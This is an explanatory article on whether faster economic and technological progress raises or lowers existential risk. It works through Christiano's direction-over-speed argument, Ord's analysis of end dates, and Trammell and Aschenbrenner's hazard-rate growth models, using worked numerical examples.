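# Economic growth and existential risk: Christiano, Aschenbrenner and Trammell on the speed and direction of progress

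## The speed of progress, its direction, and the risk of catastrophe

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether faster technological and economic progress makes a civilisation-ending catastrophe more or less likely. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became known for research on AI alignment, argued in 2014 that the overall speed of progress matters little in the long run, and that its direction, meaning the order in which technologies arrive, matters much more. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner built economic models in which faster progress often raises the chance that civilisation survives.

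Both sides want civilisation to survive, but they can still disagree because technology has produced both vaccines and nuclear weapons, so more of it could help or harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the case for slowing down at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and see it again in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call to pause AI development. In response, they point to technologies that protect societies. Vaccines make societies less vulnerable to plagues, and advances in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, may make them less vulnerable to nuclear war.

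Sometimes a single line of research does both. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests. They accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Bostrom adds that genetic medicine will also bring better vaccines, but that nothing guarantees defence will keep up with offence.

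### Measuring the risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom's wider definition also includes any event that permanently and drastically reduces the potential of intelligent life from Earth. He would therefore count a permanent halt to technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people went on living. The halt would not in itself be a catastrophe under the narrower definition, which leaves open how long the halted society would last.

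The narrower definition also leaves out some bad futures. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) counts only disasters that kill most people or reduce their welfare to roughly nothing, so he explicitly excludes the irreversible spread of authoritarian rule across the world. These models therefore offer little guidance to someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than extinction.

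The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time, usually a year, that an existential catastrophe happens. A commonly used figure of 0.1 percent a year goes back to the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner tune their simulation so that today's hazard rate comes out near it. The figure is a convenient round number that nobody has measured, and it can't be measured in the usual way because there are no past human extinctions to count. Natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes seem to contribute very little, so the models deal with dangers that people create. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year.

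At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving any one year is 99.9 percent, and the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. A quicker method is to add up the hazard rate over the century, which gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and then calculate e^(−0.1), where e is about 2.718. This also gives about 0.90.

Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). X is not a probability and can be larger than 1. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the running total would reach 1 after a thousand years, leaving a 37 percent chance of survival. After ten thousand years it would reach 10, leaving about one chance in 22,000. Any constant rate above zero, however small, would make X infinite and the chance of survival zero if it lasted for ever.

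If the hazard rate falls fast enough, civilisation has a chance of never destroying itself. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century. The first century then adds about 0.072 to the total hazard, the second 0.036 and the third 0.018, and the sum never passes 0.145. That gives civilisation about an 87 percent chance of never destroying itself, though some natural disaster will presumably end it one day. If the rate instead fell to a half of its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the total would grow without limit and the long-run chance of survival would still be zero.

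This is why writers on the subject care whether humanity is in a "time of perils", a period when existential risk is high but will fall if civilisation survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit both held versions of this view.

The hazard rate and cumulative risk can also move in opposite directions. One society might face a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year for a century before reaching perfect safety, while another faces 0.3 percent a year for twenty years before reaching it. The second society's annual risk is three times as high, but its cumulative risk is 0.06 rather than 0.1, and its chance of surviving is 94 percent rather than 90. So evidence that a change makes the next decade more dangerous does not show that it makes catastrophe more likely overall, though people often infer this in casual arguments about "risky" progress.

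### Four changes that people confuse

"Faster progress" can mean several things. Suppose a society, on its present course, will learn to engineer deadly pathogens in year 20 and develop vaccines that stop them in year 40. It will be vulnerable for the twenty years in between. This example optimistically assumes that the vaccines work perfectly.

| Change | Pathogen engineering arrives | Vaccines arrive | Years of exposure |
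|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 |
| Ten-year leap forward in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 |
| Ten-year leap forward in year 25 | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 |
| Double speed for good from year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 |
| Permanent stop in year 10 | Never | Never | None |
| Permanent stop in year 30 | Year 20 | Never | Without end |
| Different order | Year 45 | Year 30 | None |

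Acceleration means passing through the same sequence of technology levels in less time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an acceleration temporary if growth is faster only across some limited range of technology levels. The extreme case is a sudden leap to a higher level, and its effect on the pathogen risk depends on when it happens. A ten-year leap in year 5 brings both inventions forward by ten years and leaves the gap between them unchanged, though it spares the society ten years of whatever other dangers it faced at that stage. The same leap in year 25 removes half of the dangerous gap. People who say that growth "just brings everything forward" have the first case in mind, while those who say that it "gets us through the danger sooner" have the second.

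A permanent acceleration makes growth faster from then on. It halves the gap in the example and every later gap, including those between inventions nobody has thought of yet. A leap skips one stretch of time, and growth then continues at its old pace.

Stagnation means staying at one technology level for ever. The table tracks only the danger from pathogens, so stopping in year 10, before they arrive, looks like the safest choice. But the society would keep its nuclear arsenals and everything else it had in year 10, and any constant hazard rate above zero that lasts for ever reduces the chance of survival to zero. Stopping in year 30 is worse still, because it keeps the society in the gap. A pause that later ends is a delay rather than stagnation. It is the reverse of a leap forward, and its effect also depends on when it comes.

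None of these changes makes the vaccines arrive first. That requires slowing pathogen engineering, speeding up vaccine development, or both, and the society's average rate of progress may hardly change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models mostly concern speed, and their central results are about a balanced acceleration, in which every technology advances together. But they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

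Few real policies affect only the speed of progress or only its direction. More money for biology in general speeds up both inventions in the example, and a ban on certain virus experiments might also slow the vaccines, because vaccine researchers use some of the same methods.

### Bostrom's principle

Trying to influence the order in which technologies are developed is called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, traces the term, though not the concept, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom's principle is that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous.

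Bostrom came to focus on the order in which technologies arrive because he was pessimistic about bans. He thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does limited harm. But for others, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could destroy humanity. People do have some influence over how quickly each technology arrives, and therefore over the order.

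In biotechnology, he wanted progress on vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. He wanted governments to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. He considered work that advances offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when it was done by countries one trusts.

Applying the principle takes judgement about which technologies are safe and which are dangerous, as Bostrom's own choices show. In 2002 he put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth hastening, even though he had listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct. He reasoned that people would have to face that danger at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help them with the other dangers, particularly self-replicating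 nanotechnology. A reader who thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how much safety research comes first could accept the same principle and conclude that superintelligence should be delayed.

### State risk and transition risk

That reasoning about superintelligence treats its danger as something to go through once, but other dangers are ongoing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the two kinds, and *State vs. step risk*, a short entry on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's online forum), defines them in a way that most later writers could accept.

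State risk is the risk a society faces for as long as it stays in a given condition, and it accumulates over time. The standard example is an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. In the growth models, the relevant condition is the level of technology. The years of exposure in the table carry state risk because each additional year with the pathogens and without the vaccines brings another chance of disaster.

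Transition risk, which Bostrom's book calls "step risk", comes from developing or introducing something new. One example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried at the time might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as the first existential risk created by humans, because decision-makers can only go by what is known at the time. The risk came from the test itself, so holding the test ten years later with the same knowledge would have been just as risky, although ten more years of physics might have settled the question beforehand.

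One technology can carry both kinds of risk. The nuclear test was over in a moment, but the arsenals that followed have posed a danger every year since. Man-made risks can therefore be lasting ones, so the EA Forum entry seems too quick to conclude that most existential risk probably comes from transitions. It bases that conclusion on the premise that people create most existential risk. How the total divides between the two kinds is an open question. The answer matters a great deal because a society can spend less time in a dangerous condition by moving faster, but it cannot in the same way reduce the number of dangerous steps it is going to take anyway.

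### The main texts

The economists have revised their work several times under one title, so the dates matter.

- 2014: Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, published his essay on progress on the EA Forum. It is an informal argument with no mathematical model.
- September 2019: Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, circulated a draft dated 2 September and marked "preliminary". In it Aschenbrenner presents his model as a formal version of Bostrom's differential technological development, and thanks Philip Trammell for his mentorship.
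- 2020: The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, issued the work as a working paper, Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*.
- 2024: Trammell, an economist at the same institute, became co-author, and the institute issued a new working paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*. A further version carries the date 7 December 2024. By then Aschenbrenner also worked at Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm that he had founded.
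- December 2025: Stanford's Digital Economy Lab posted a rewritten paper dated 23 December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*. The 2024 versions ask what acceleration does to risk. The rewritten one asks which rate of technological growth makes cumulative risk smallest. A version of 5 January 2026 also exists, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI, cites it.

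## Christiano's argument that direction matters more than speed

*On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) responds to an argument Christiano often met among academics, engineers and philanthropists. They reason that progress in science, technology and the economy has made life better for centuries and helped societies cope with trouble, so more of it will probably do the same. Christiano agreed with much of this argument. He thought society greatly underestimates the welfare gains from progress, and that anyone concerned only with people living in the next hundred years, perhaps even the next five hundred, should treat progress as a dominant consideration. He called the disagreement painful, partly because slower growth would harm people alive today, and especially their children and grandchildren.

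Christiano was arguing with people who also care about the far future. He values a future person's welfare nearly as much as a living person's. Because so many people may live in the future, their combined welfare matters far more to him than that of everyone alive today. Someone who gives future people little weight could accept the rest of his argument and still put growth first.

Christiano had worked on the question the year before, on his blog Rational Altruist. In *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013), he argued that faster progress changes how soon humanity reaches its destination but not the destination itself. In *The value of prosperity* (2013), he asked what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1 percent. Mostly, the things people were already paying for would arrive sooner, but so would some harms that are by-products of the same activity. He left open which effect was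 larger.

### Why past progress is weak evidence about the far future

Christiano accepts that progress and welfare have risen together. He thinks this happened because better technology improves life at the time and also helps people develop still better technology. Given that explanation, the historical record gives us no extra reason to believe that progress generally tends to make things turn out well. Similarly, if someone's savings have risen every month for thirty years because part of their salary goes into the account, anyone who knows this learns nothing more from those thirty years about what will happen to the savings after retirement.

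The important question is whether the same mechanism will still work in the far future. Christiano thinks it won't, because material progress must level off long before human society ends. Our distant descendants will live in a world where further progress hardly improves anything, and growth today will make that world arrive sooner but won't make it any better.

Christiano relies on a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson to argue that growth will level off. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, started with about ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. In ten thousand years it would double about 667 times and grow 10^200 times as large. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. Each atom would therefore have to support 10^130 of today's world economies, enough for 10^140 people at today's standard of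 living. Some online copies of these texts lose the superscript and print the last figure as "10140".

Christiano also gives 10^140 for a different scenario, in which growth continues at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining lifetime. This is a mistake, and it understates his case. The sun has roughly five billion years left, so there would be about 33,000 doublings, which gives a number with some ten thousand digits.

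Growth would hit the limit well before ten thousand years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that after three thousand years of growth at today's rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living. It also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

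The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the blog Econlib (2009) that people might become better off without using more matter. He imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine where whatever that person thinks happens. If the person finds the virtual world a good substitute for a real one, Caplan asked, why not call their standard of living infinitely higher than ours?

Hanson replied by imagining someone living at subsistence level who is cautious about risk, so that an income has to be four times as large to be worth twice as much to them. This person is offered a certain move to today's average standard of living, about twenty times higher. If a life 10^140 times better than subsistence were possible, they should turn the offer down and roll 69 ten-sided dice instead, getting the better life only if every die came up 1. It's hard to believe any virtual world could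 be worth that gamble. This is a judgement about what people value, so physics can't settle it. But Christiano's argument doesn't require an exact ceiling, only that progress becomes very slow early in humanity's total lifespan.

This argument depends on civilisation lasting a long time. If it lasts only another six or seven centuries, it may end before growth levels off, and faster growth would then improve most of its remaining future.

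### Why faster progress brings the problems sooner too

To separate medium-term gains from long-term ones, Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living between 1800 and 1900 would have much better lives. After that, everything would happen as it actually did, but a hundred years earlier.

Christiano argues that people create almost all the problems that could permanently damage human prospects, since asteroids rarely strike and stars burn down slowly. In 2014 he thought people could barely do permanent damage yet, except through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war, so nearly all the danger would come from future technologies. He answered the objection that a richer society will be better prepared by writing that faster progress improves people's ability to cope, "but it also hastens the arrival of the problems at almost the same rate."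 In the terms of the growth models, he treats the danger as mainly transition risk.

If he is right, what matters is how fast people create problems compared with how fast they learn to solve them. Christiano concludes that differential intellectual progress is about ten times more important than absolute intellectual progress. He doesn't derive this figure, so it is best read as a rough judgement. His argument also covers the relative growth of wealth, technology and population, not just the order in which inventions arrive. Growing wealth might do harm while technology does good, in which case a society would be safest if it were as poor as possible for its level of technology. Or population growth might be the one harmful part. We can't tell which of these is true from the past benefits of progress, because those came from its effect on living standards at the time.

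Christiano considers two further ways in which speed might matter. The first is that progress might stop on some calendar date, say in 2100, and leave humanity permanently at the level it had reached. He finds this implausible because nearly everything that could stop progress is a result of human activity, and would come sooner if progress were faster.

The other possibility is that fast growth creates momentum, because people in fast-growing societies may become more cooperative and so handle each problem better. This objection has to be about speed rather than wealth, since a society at a given level of development is equally wealthy however quickly it got there. Christiano grants some evidence that faster progress makes people nicer, but considers the long-run benefit speculative. He also doubts that extra momentum was needed, because technology has advanced more or less continuously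 for a thousand years with no sign that it was about to stall. This is a fair account of the past, but it doesn't rule out a future stall.

### Asteroids and aliens

A commenter on the essay raised dangers that don't depend on human progress, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or hostile aliens, which a more advanced society would have a better chance of surviving. Christiano put the combined chance of these below 0.01 percent a year, with aliens contributing very little. The commenter replied that this isn't small, because if progress continues for another thousand years, the chance of such an event in that time is nearly 10 percent.

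Christiano answered that the benefit of speeding up progress by one year is one less year of the risk that doesn't depend on progress, no matter how long that risk would last. Suppose this risk is 0.01 percent a year until an invention a thousand years from now removes it. Moving everything forward by one year shortens the period of risk from 1,000 years to 999 and lowers the cumulative risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. If the invention were ten thousand years away, the reduction would still be 0.01 percentage points.

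This concession matters because the same arithmetic applies to any state risk, including man-made ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth starts from this point.

For natural dangers, though, even 0.01 percent looks much too high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated a limit on the yearly risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A yearly risk of one in 87,000 would have given it only about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and the same reasoning gives the limit of one in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. At that limit, the protection from natural extinction gained by speeding up progress by a year is almost ninety times smaller than Christiano's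 ceiling.

This record may be biased, since nobody would be here to study it if humans had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. When chance plays a substantial part in the timing, observers would usually have a short history behind them if the extinction rate were high, so a long history is still evidence of a low rate. The bound fails if science always takes a fixed and very long time to develop, which they consider implausible. It also covers only dangers that our ancestors faced too, so it does not apply to engineered diseases or to aliens who came because they had detected our radio signals.

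The low natural rate supports Christiano's premise that most of the danger is man-made, but it can't show how large that danger is. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, says new technology will probably make more devastating weapons possible. But it also stresses that extinction would be hard to bring about, because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment where people live.

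The same commenter also objected that people have a record of speeding up progress, but it is much less clear that anyone can steer it or tell which direction is good. I think this objection has more force in practice. Christiano replied that efforts to improve institutions and human decision-making have succeeded before, and that they needed to achieve very little to be worth more than a 0.01 percent reduction in risk. He also thought that even against natural disasters, work aimed directly at them would protect people better than general progress, because so little money goes into that work.

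In his earlier *Contributing to tech progress* (2013), Christiano noted that funding one field raises the cost of hiring researchers and draws them away from other fields. This suggests that donors affect the direction of progress whether they mean to or not, but it doesn't help them choose a good direction.

### Ord's fixed and moving end dates

So far, faster progress looks at worst unimportant. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the natural-risk estimate, asks in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) whether it could be harmful. He imagines science, technology, the economy, population, culture and moral norms all advancing by one year together. Since life has generally been improving, each later year would then be better than it would have been. But humanity will end some day, and the value of the advance depends on how it affects the end date.

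Suppose a civilisation has five years left and its quality of life would be 10 in the first year, 20 in the second, and so on up to 50.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Progress advances a year, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| Progress advances a year, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | None | 140 |

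With a fixed end date, the civilisation skips a year worth 10 and gains one worth 60 at the end. The sun burning out or an unpreventable asteroid strike would set such a date. If the end moves forward too, the civilisation skips the year worth 10 and gains nothing. That could happen if some future invention were bound to destroy humanity soon after its discovery. Ord also suggests that progress might bring forward an end caused by nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy.

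When the end comes a year earlier, the average quality of the years people live through rises from 30 to 35. Ord instead averages over the whole period up to the original end date, including the lost year, and gets 28. He acknowledges that some theories of population ethics may avoid his conclusion, in which case he says the value of progress would depend on which theory is right. The result also assumes present years are worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good about the present would prefer to skip a year of it.

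Even a modest chance that the end date is fixed can make faster progress worthwhile. In the table, the threshold is one in six, where the possible gain of a year worth 60 balances the certain loss of a year worth 10. In Ord's own example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10 percent chance is enough. He calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

He argues that historians' evidence about living standards can't settle whether advancing progress is good, because it has no bearing on whether progress also brings the end closer. He does not claim that advancing progress is bad or try to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he allows that progress may still be better than stagnation. He also considers the view that societies need steady growth to stay stable, and replies that this might justify raising growth from 2 percent but not from 5. Unless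 defenders of this view also address how growth affects the end date, he adds, they can show at most that people must accept a shorter future to avoid collapse.

The table also helps show why Christiano cares so much more about direction than speed. Suppose quality of life levels off at 50 and stays there for a million years. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains only 40, since one more year at 50 replaces a year at 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, advancing progress loses 10. Lowering the chance of an early extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about 50,000. The gap on these invented numbers is far more than ten to one, though a real comparison would also depend on how hard each change is to achieve.

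The comparison assumes that advancing progress by a year doesn't change the chance of an early extinction, but Ord discusses in his footnotes how it might. If there is some chance of extinction each year, the advance might shift the whole survival curve a year earlier. Society would then take on the risk of the skipped year all at once, as with transition risk. Alternatively, the advance might shift the hazard rate a year earlier, so that society avoids the risk of the skipped year, as with state risk. Ord describes Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2024 model as a promising way to cover both possibilities and the cases in between.

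### What Christiano would do differently

Christiano expects poverty relief to speed up progress and to improve people's lives over the next two hundred years. He sees little reason to think it improves society in the very long run, and he finds the arguments for such an improvement more speculative than the arguments for work aimed directly at the long-term future.

He takes a similar view of artificial intelligence. Faster AI progress would hugely benefit the present generation, but he thinks understanding where AI is heading and how it will develop is probably more important, because it makes a bad outcome less likely. He admits that such forecasting will change the world much less than building AI will, but he doesn't consider this a sufficient argument against forecasting, since the people building AI mainly change when it arrives.

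He also ranks better decision-making, and probably greater human intelligence, above other productivity gains such as those from automation. He therefore favours work on cognitive enhancement and group decision-making over typical business ventures.

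## How faster growth could raise the chance of survival

Christiano argued that a year's progress spares humanity a year of risk from asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to man-made dangers. If nuclear arsenals and modern biology already pose an existential risk of about 0.1 percent a year, avoiding a year of that risk is worth far more than Christiano allowed.

In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that once a dangerous technology exists, progress can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They derive both effects in the version of 7 December 2024, first in a model with no safety policy and then in one where a planner chooses the policy.

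### When risk depends only on technology

In the first of the 2024 models, technology rises without limit, and each level has its own hazard rate, which is always above zero. The rate reflects everything people can do at that level, from engineering pathogens to making vaccines.

We can add up the risk year by year, or we can add it up level by level. Suppose society takes fifty years to cross some stretch of technology, at a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. That stretch adds 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 to cumulative risk. If society crosses it in twenty-five years, it adds only 0.05. For very thin stretches, the sum becomes

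X = ∫ h(A) ÷ s(A) dA

where A is the level of technology, h(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) is how fast technology is rising when it gets there. Speed appears only in the denominator. Crossing any stretch faster therefore shrinks what that stretch adds, and leaves the rest of the sum alone.

If X, the total hazard over all time, is finite, any acceleration lowers it and makes survival more likely. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain and the acceleration does no harm.

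A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite X finite. Suppose the hazard rate halves whenever the technology level doubles. If the level rises by the same amount every century, the rate falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting value, and X is infinite. Doubling the speed only halves X, which leaves it infinite. But if the level grows with the square of time, the rate falls to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, and X is finite.

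All this applies only to state risk. Crossing a level faster does not protect humanity from an invention that destroys it soon after being discovered, like the one in Ord's example.

Faster growth can raise annual risk at first while lowering cumulative risk, so it can look riskier than it is. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth may only seem risky for this reason, but that concern for the short term can still justify slowing technology. Someone who cares only about the next twenty years may therefore have a better reason to slow down than someone who cares about the next million years.

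The leap in technology must be permanent. If technology jumped ahead for a year and then fell back to its old path, people would face the later hazard rate for that year without skipping any period of risk.

To illustrate the opposite extreme, stagnation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rise of biotechnology again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the December 2025 version as calling stagnation safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks", and concludes that pausing only prolongs the danger and makes eventual catastrophe certain. I think this confuses a pause with stagnation. A five-year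 pause at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.005 to cumulative risk, and then progress resumes.

The technology-only model gives no reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up means relying on what the authors admit is a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Aschenbrenner's safety sector

Aschenbrenner had already proposed a reason for the trend to reverse in the 2019 draft. In that model, one sector of the economy makes consumption goods and another makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, non-proliferation treaties and protective equipment for laboratories. Each sector has its own workers, and its own scientists who improve its technology. The hazard rate is

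k × C^ε ÷ H^η

where C is total consumption, H is the total quantity of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises risk, and η sets how strongly safety goods lower it. (Aschenbrenner writes η as β, a letter with another meaning in the 2024 paper.) The model uses totals, not amounts per person, because the danger of an engineered pathogen escaping depends on how much hazardous research the whole world does.

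If both sectors double in size, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−η). Aschenbrenner calls ε − η the scale effect and uses it to measure how fragile the world is. Some earlier economists assumed that a fixed share of output would always be enough to avert a given catastrophe, which implicitly set the scale effect to zero.

| If both sectors grow together, risk | Society spends a fixed share on safety | Society chooses the best share as it grows |
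|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hazard rate falls to zero | Hazard rate falls to zero |
| Rises moderately | Hazard rate rises without limit | Hazard rate may rise, then fall |
| Rises steeply, and research soon yields less and less | Hazard rate rises without limit | Catastrophe may be unavoidable |

In the middle case, a society that always spent 5 percent of its output on safety would be doomed, while one that raised the share as it grew richer might survive. Aschenbrenner expects people to raise it because a rich person gains little from consuming more and has a lot to lose by dying. They would do so even if they were impatient and didn't care about distant generations.

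Economists have described a similar rise and fall for pollution, known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Countries pollute more as they industrialise, then pay to clean up once they are rich. Aschenbrenner's version for catastrophes is known as the existential risk Kuznets curve. While risk is rising along this curve, faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first but improves the chance of long-run survival.

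In this model, long-run growth comes from population growth, since more people means more scientists. Its experiments with faster growth therefore test faster population growth, and the results don't apply neatly to a policy that speeds up research with the same number of people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) mention this difference and report that numerical estimates from the older kind of model also suggested that acceleration lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

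### A planner who pays for safety

The 2024 model drops the two sectors. Technology, A, is now the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. A planner chooses x, the fraction of this that people actually consume, so consumption is C = A × x. At x = 0.9, society gives up a tenth of its possible consumption, perhaps by banning a risky production method or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

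k × A^α × x^β

Here α sets how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances if nobody takes more care, and β sets how effectively sacrifices reduce that danger. The authors assume that α is above zero, so new technology raises the risk unless policy changes. They also assume that β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the risk most.

Their most important assumption is that β is larger than α. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(α−β). If α is 1 and β is 2, the rate halves. So a society can always make itself safer by putting all its new capacity into safety, without anyone becoming poorer. If β were no larger than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing, which Aschenbrenner and Trammell regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

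The planner doesn't have to care much about the far future. In the paper's example, the planner discounts future welfare by 2 percent a year, so welfare a century from now counts about a seventh as much as welfare today.

While society is poor, people value extra consumption highly and have a less valuable future to protect. The planner sets x to 1 and accepts the rising danger. Later a point comes where one more sacrifice is worth its cost, and from then on the planner balances the two. Consuming 1 percent more raises present welfare by 1 percent of C^(1−γ), where gamma, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It also raises the hazard rate by β percent. If V is the discounted value of civilisation's whole expected future, the planner is at the right point when

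C^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × V

### Why gamma must exceed 1

When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was, which is a half if γ is 1 and about a third if γ is 1.5. If γ is 1.5, the welfare from consuming C is 2 − 2/√C, with consumption measured in units where life at C = 1 is no better than death. Welfare is 1 at C = 4 and 1.5 at C = 16, and it stays below 2 however rich people become.

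This ceiling on welfare also limits V. As consumption grows, the left side of the balance condition shrinks towards zero while V levels off, so the hazard rate must also shrink. At a gamma of 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard rate. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, so X is finite and civilisation has a chance of survival.

If gamma is below 1, welfare has no ceiling. The left side grows, V grows at the same rate in the long run, and the planner settles for a constant hazard rate, which makes catastrophe certain. A richer society has more to lose, but it still has a great deal to gain from consuming more, so it never becomes much more careful. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time, too slowly to make X finite.

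The result therefore depends on gamma, which economists estimate from ordinary behaviour, such as how people save and how much they work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put gamma above 1, and 1.5 is a conventional value. But nobody has observed how people thousands of times richer than us would value another dollar. The imaginary gambler in Hanson's reply to Caplan, who needs four times the income to be twice as well off, has a gamma of 0.5, and a planner with those preferences would make choices that leave civilisation no chance of lasting.

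### A worked example

The 2024 paper's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology | 2 percent a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Gamma | 1.5 | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Discount rate | 2 percent a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
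| Starting technology level | 2 | Makes a year of life today worth about four times annual consumption per person, roughly matching a published estimate |
| α, β and k | 1, 2 and 0.00012 | Make today's hazard rate about 0.1 percent, put the peak about 25 years from now, and make the rise and fall easy to see |

The hazard rate rises by 2 percent a year until the planner begins to act, and peaks at just under 0.2 percent a year. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent.

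At a decline of 0.4 percent a year, the hazard rate takes nearly seven centuries to fall to a tenth of its present level, and roughly two thirds of the remaining cumulative risk lies more than a hundred years ahead. The sacrifices for safety also grow. Society could consume 2 percent more each year but consumes only 0.8 percent more, so the fraction of its potential consumption that it actually consumes halves about every 58 years. People keep getting richer, but they eventually give up almost all the consumption they could have had.

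Aschenbrenner and Trammell then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years today, which raises its level by about 22 percent. Society skips ten years in which the hazard rate would have started at 0.1 percent and risen by 2 percent a year. This lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is about 0.07 points for each year of progress, or roughly seven times the most that Christiano allowed for natural dangers. But a 22 percent jump in the world's technology is a huge change, and halving the hazard rate for eighteen years would do about as much good.

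A more gradual acceleration has a second benefit under this kind of policy. People who expect faster growth have a better future to protect, so the planner may become more careful before the extra wealth arrives.

The 65 percent figure is uncertain because it assumes a β of 2, and the paper's appendix suggests that β could be much higher. The appendix uses an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending 400 billion dollars over ten years would cut the decade's existential risk from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption, which implies a β of at least 87.

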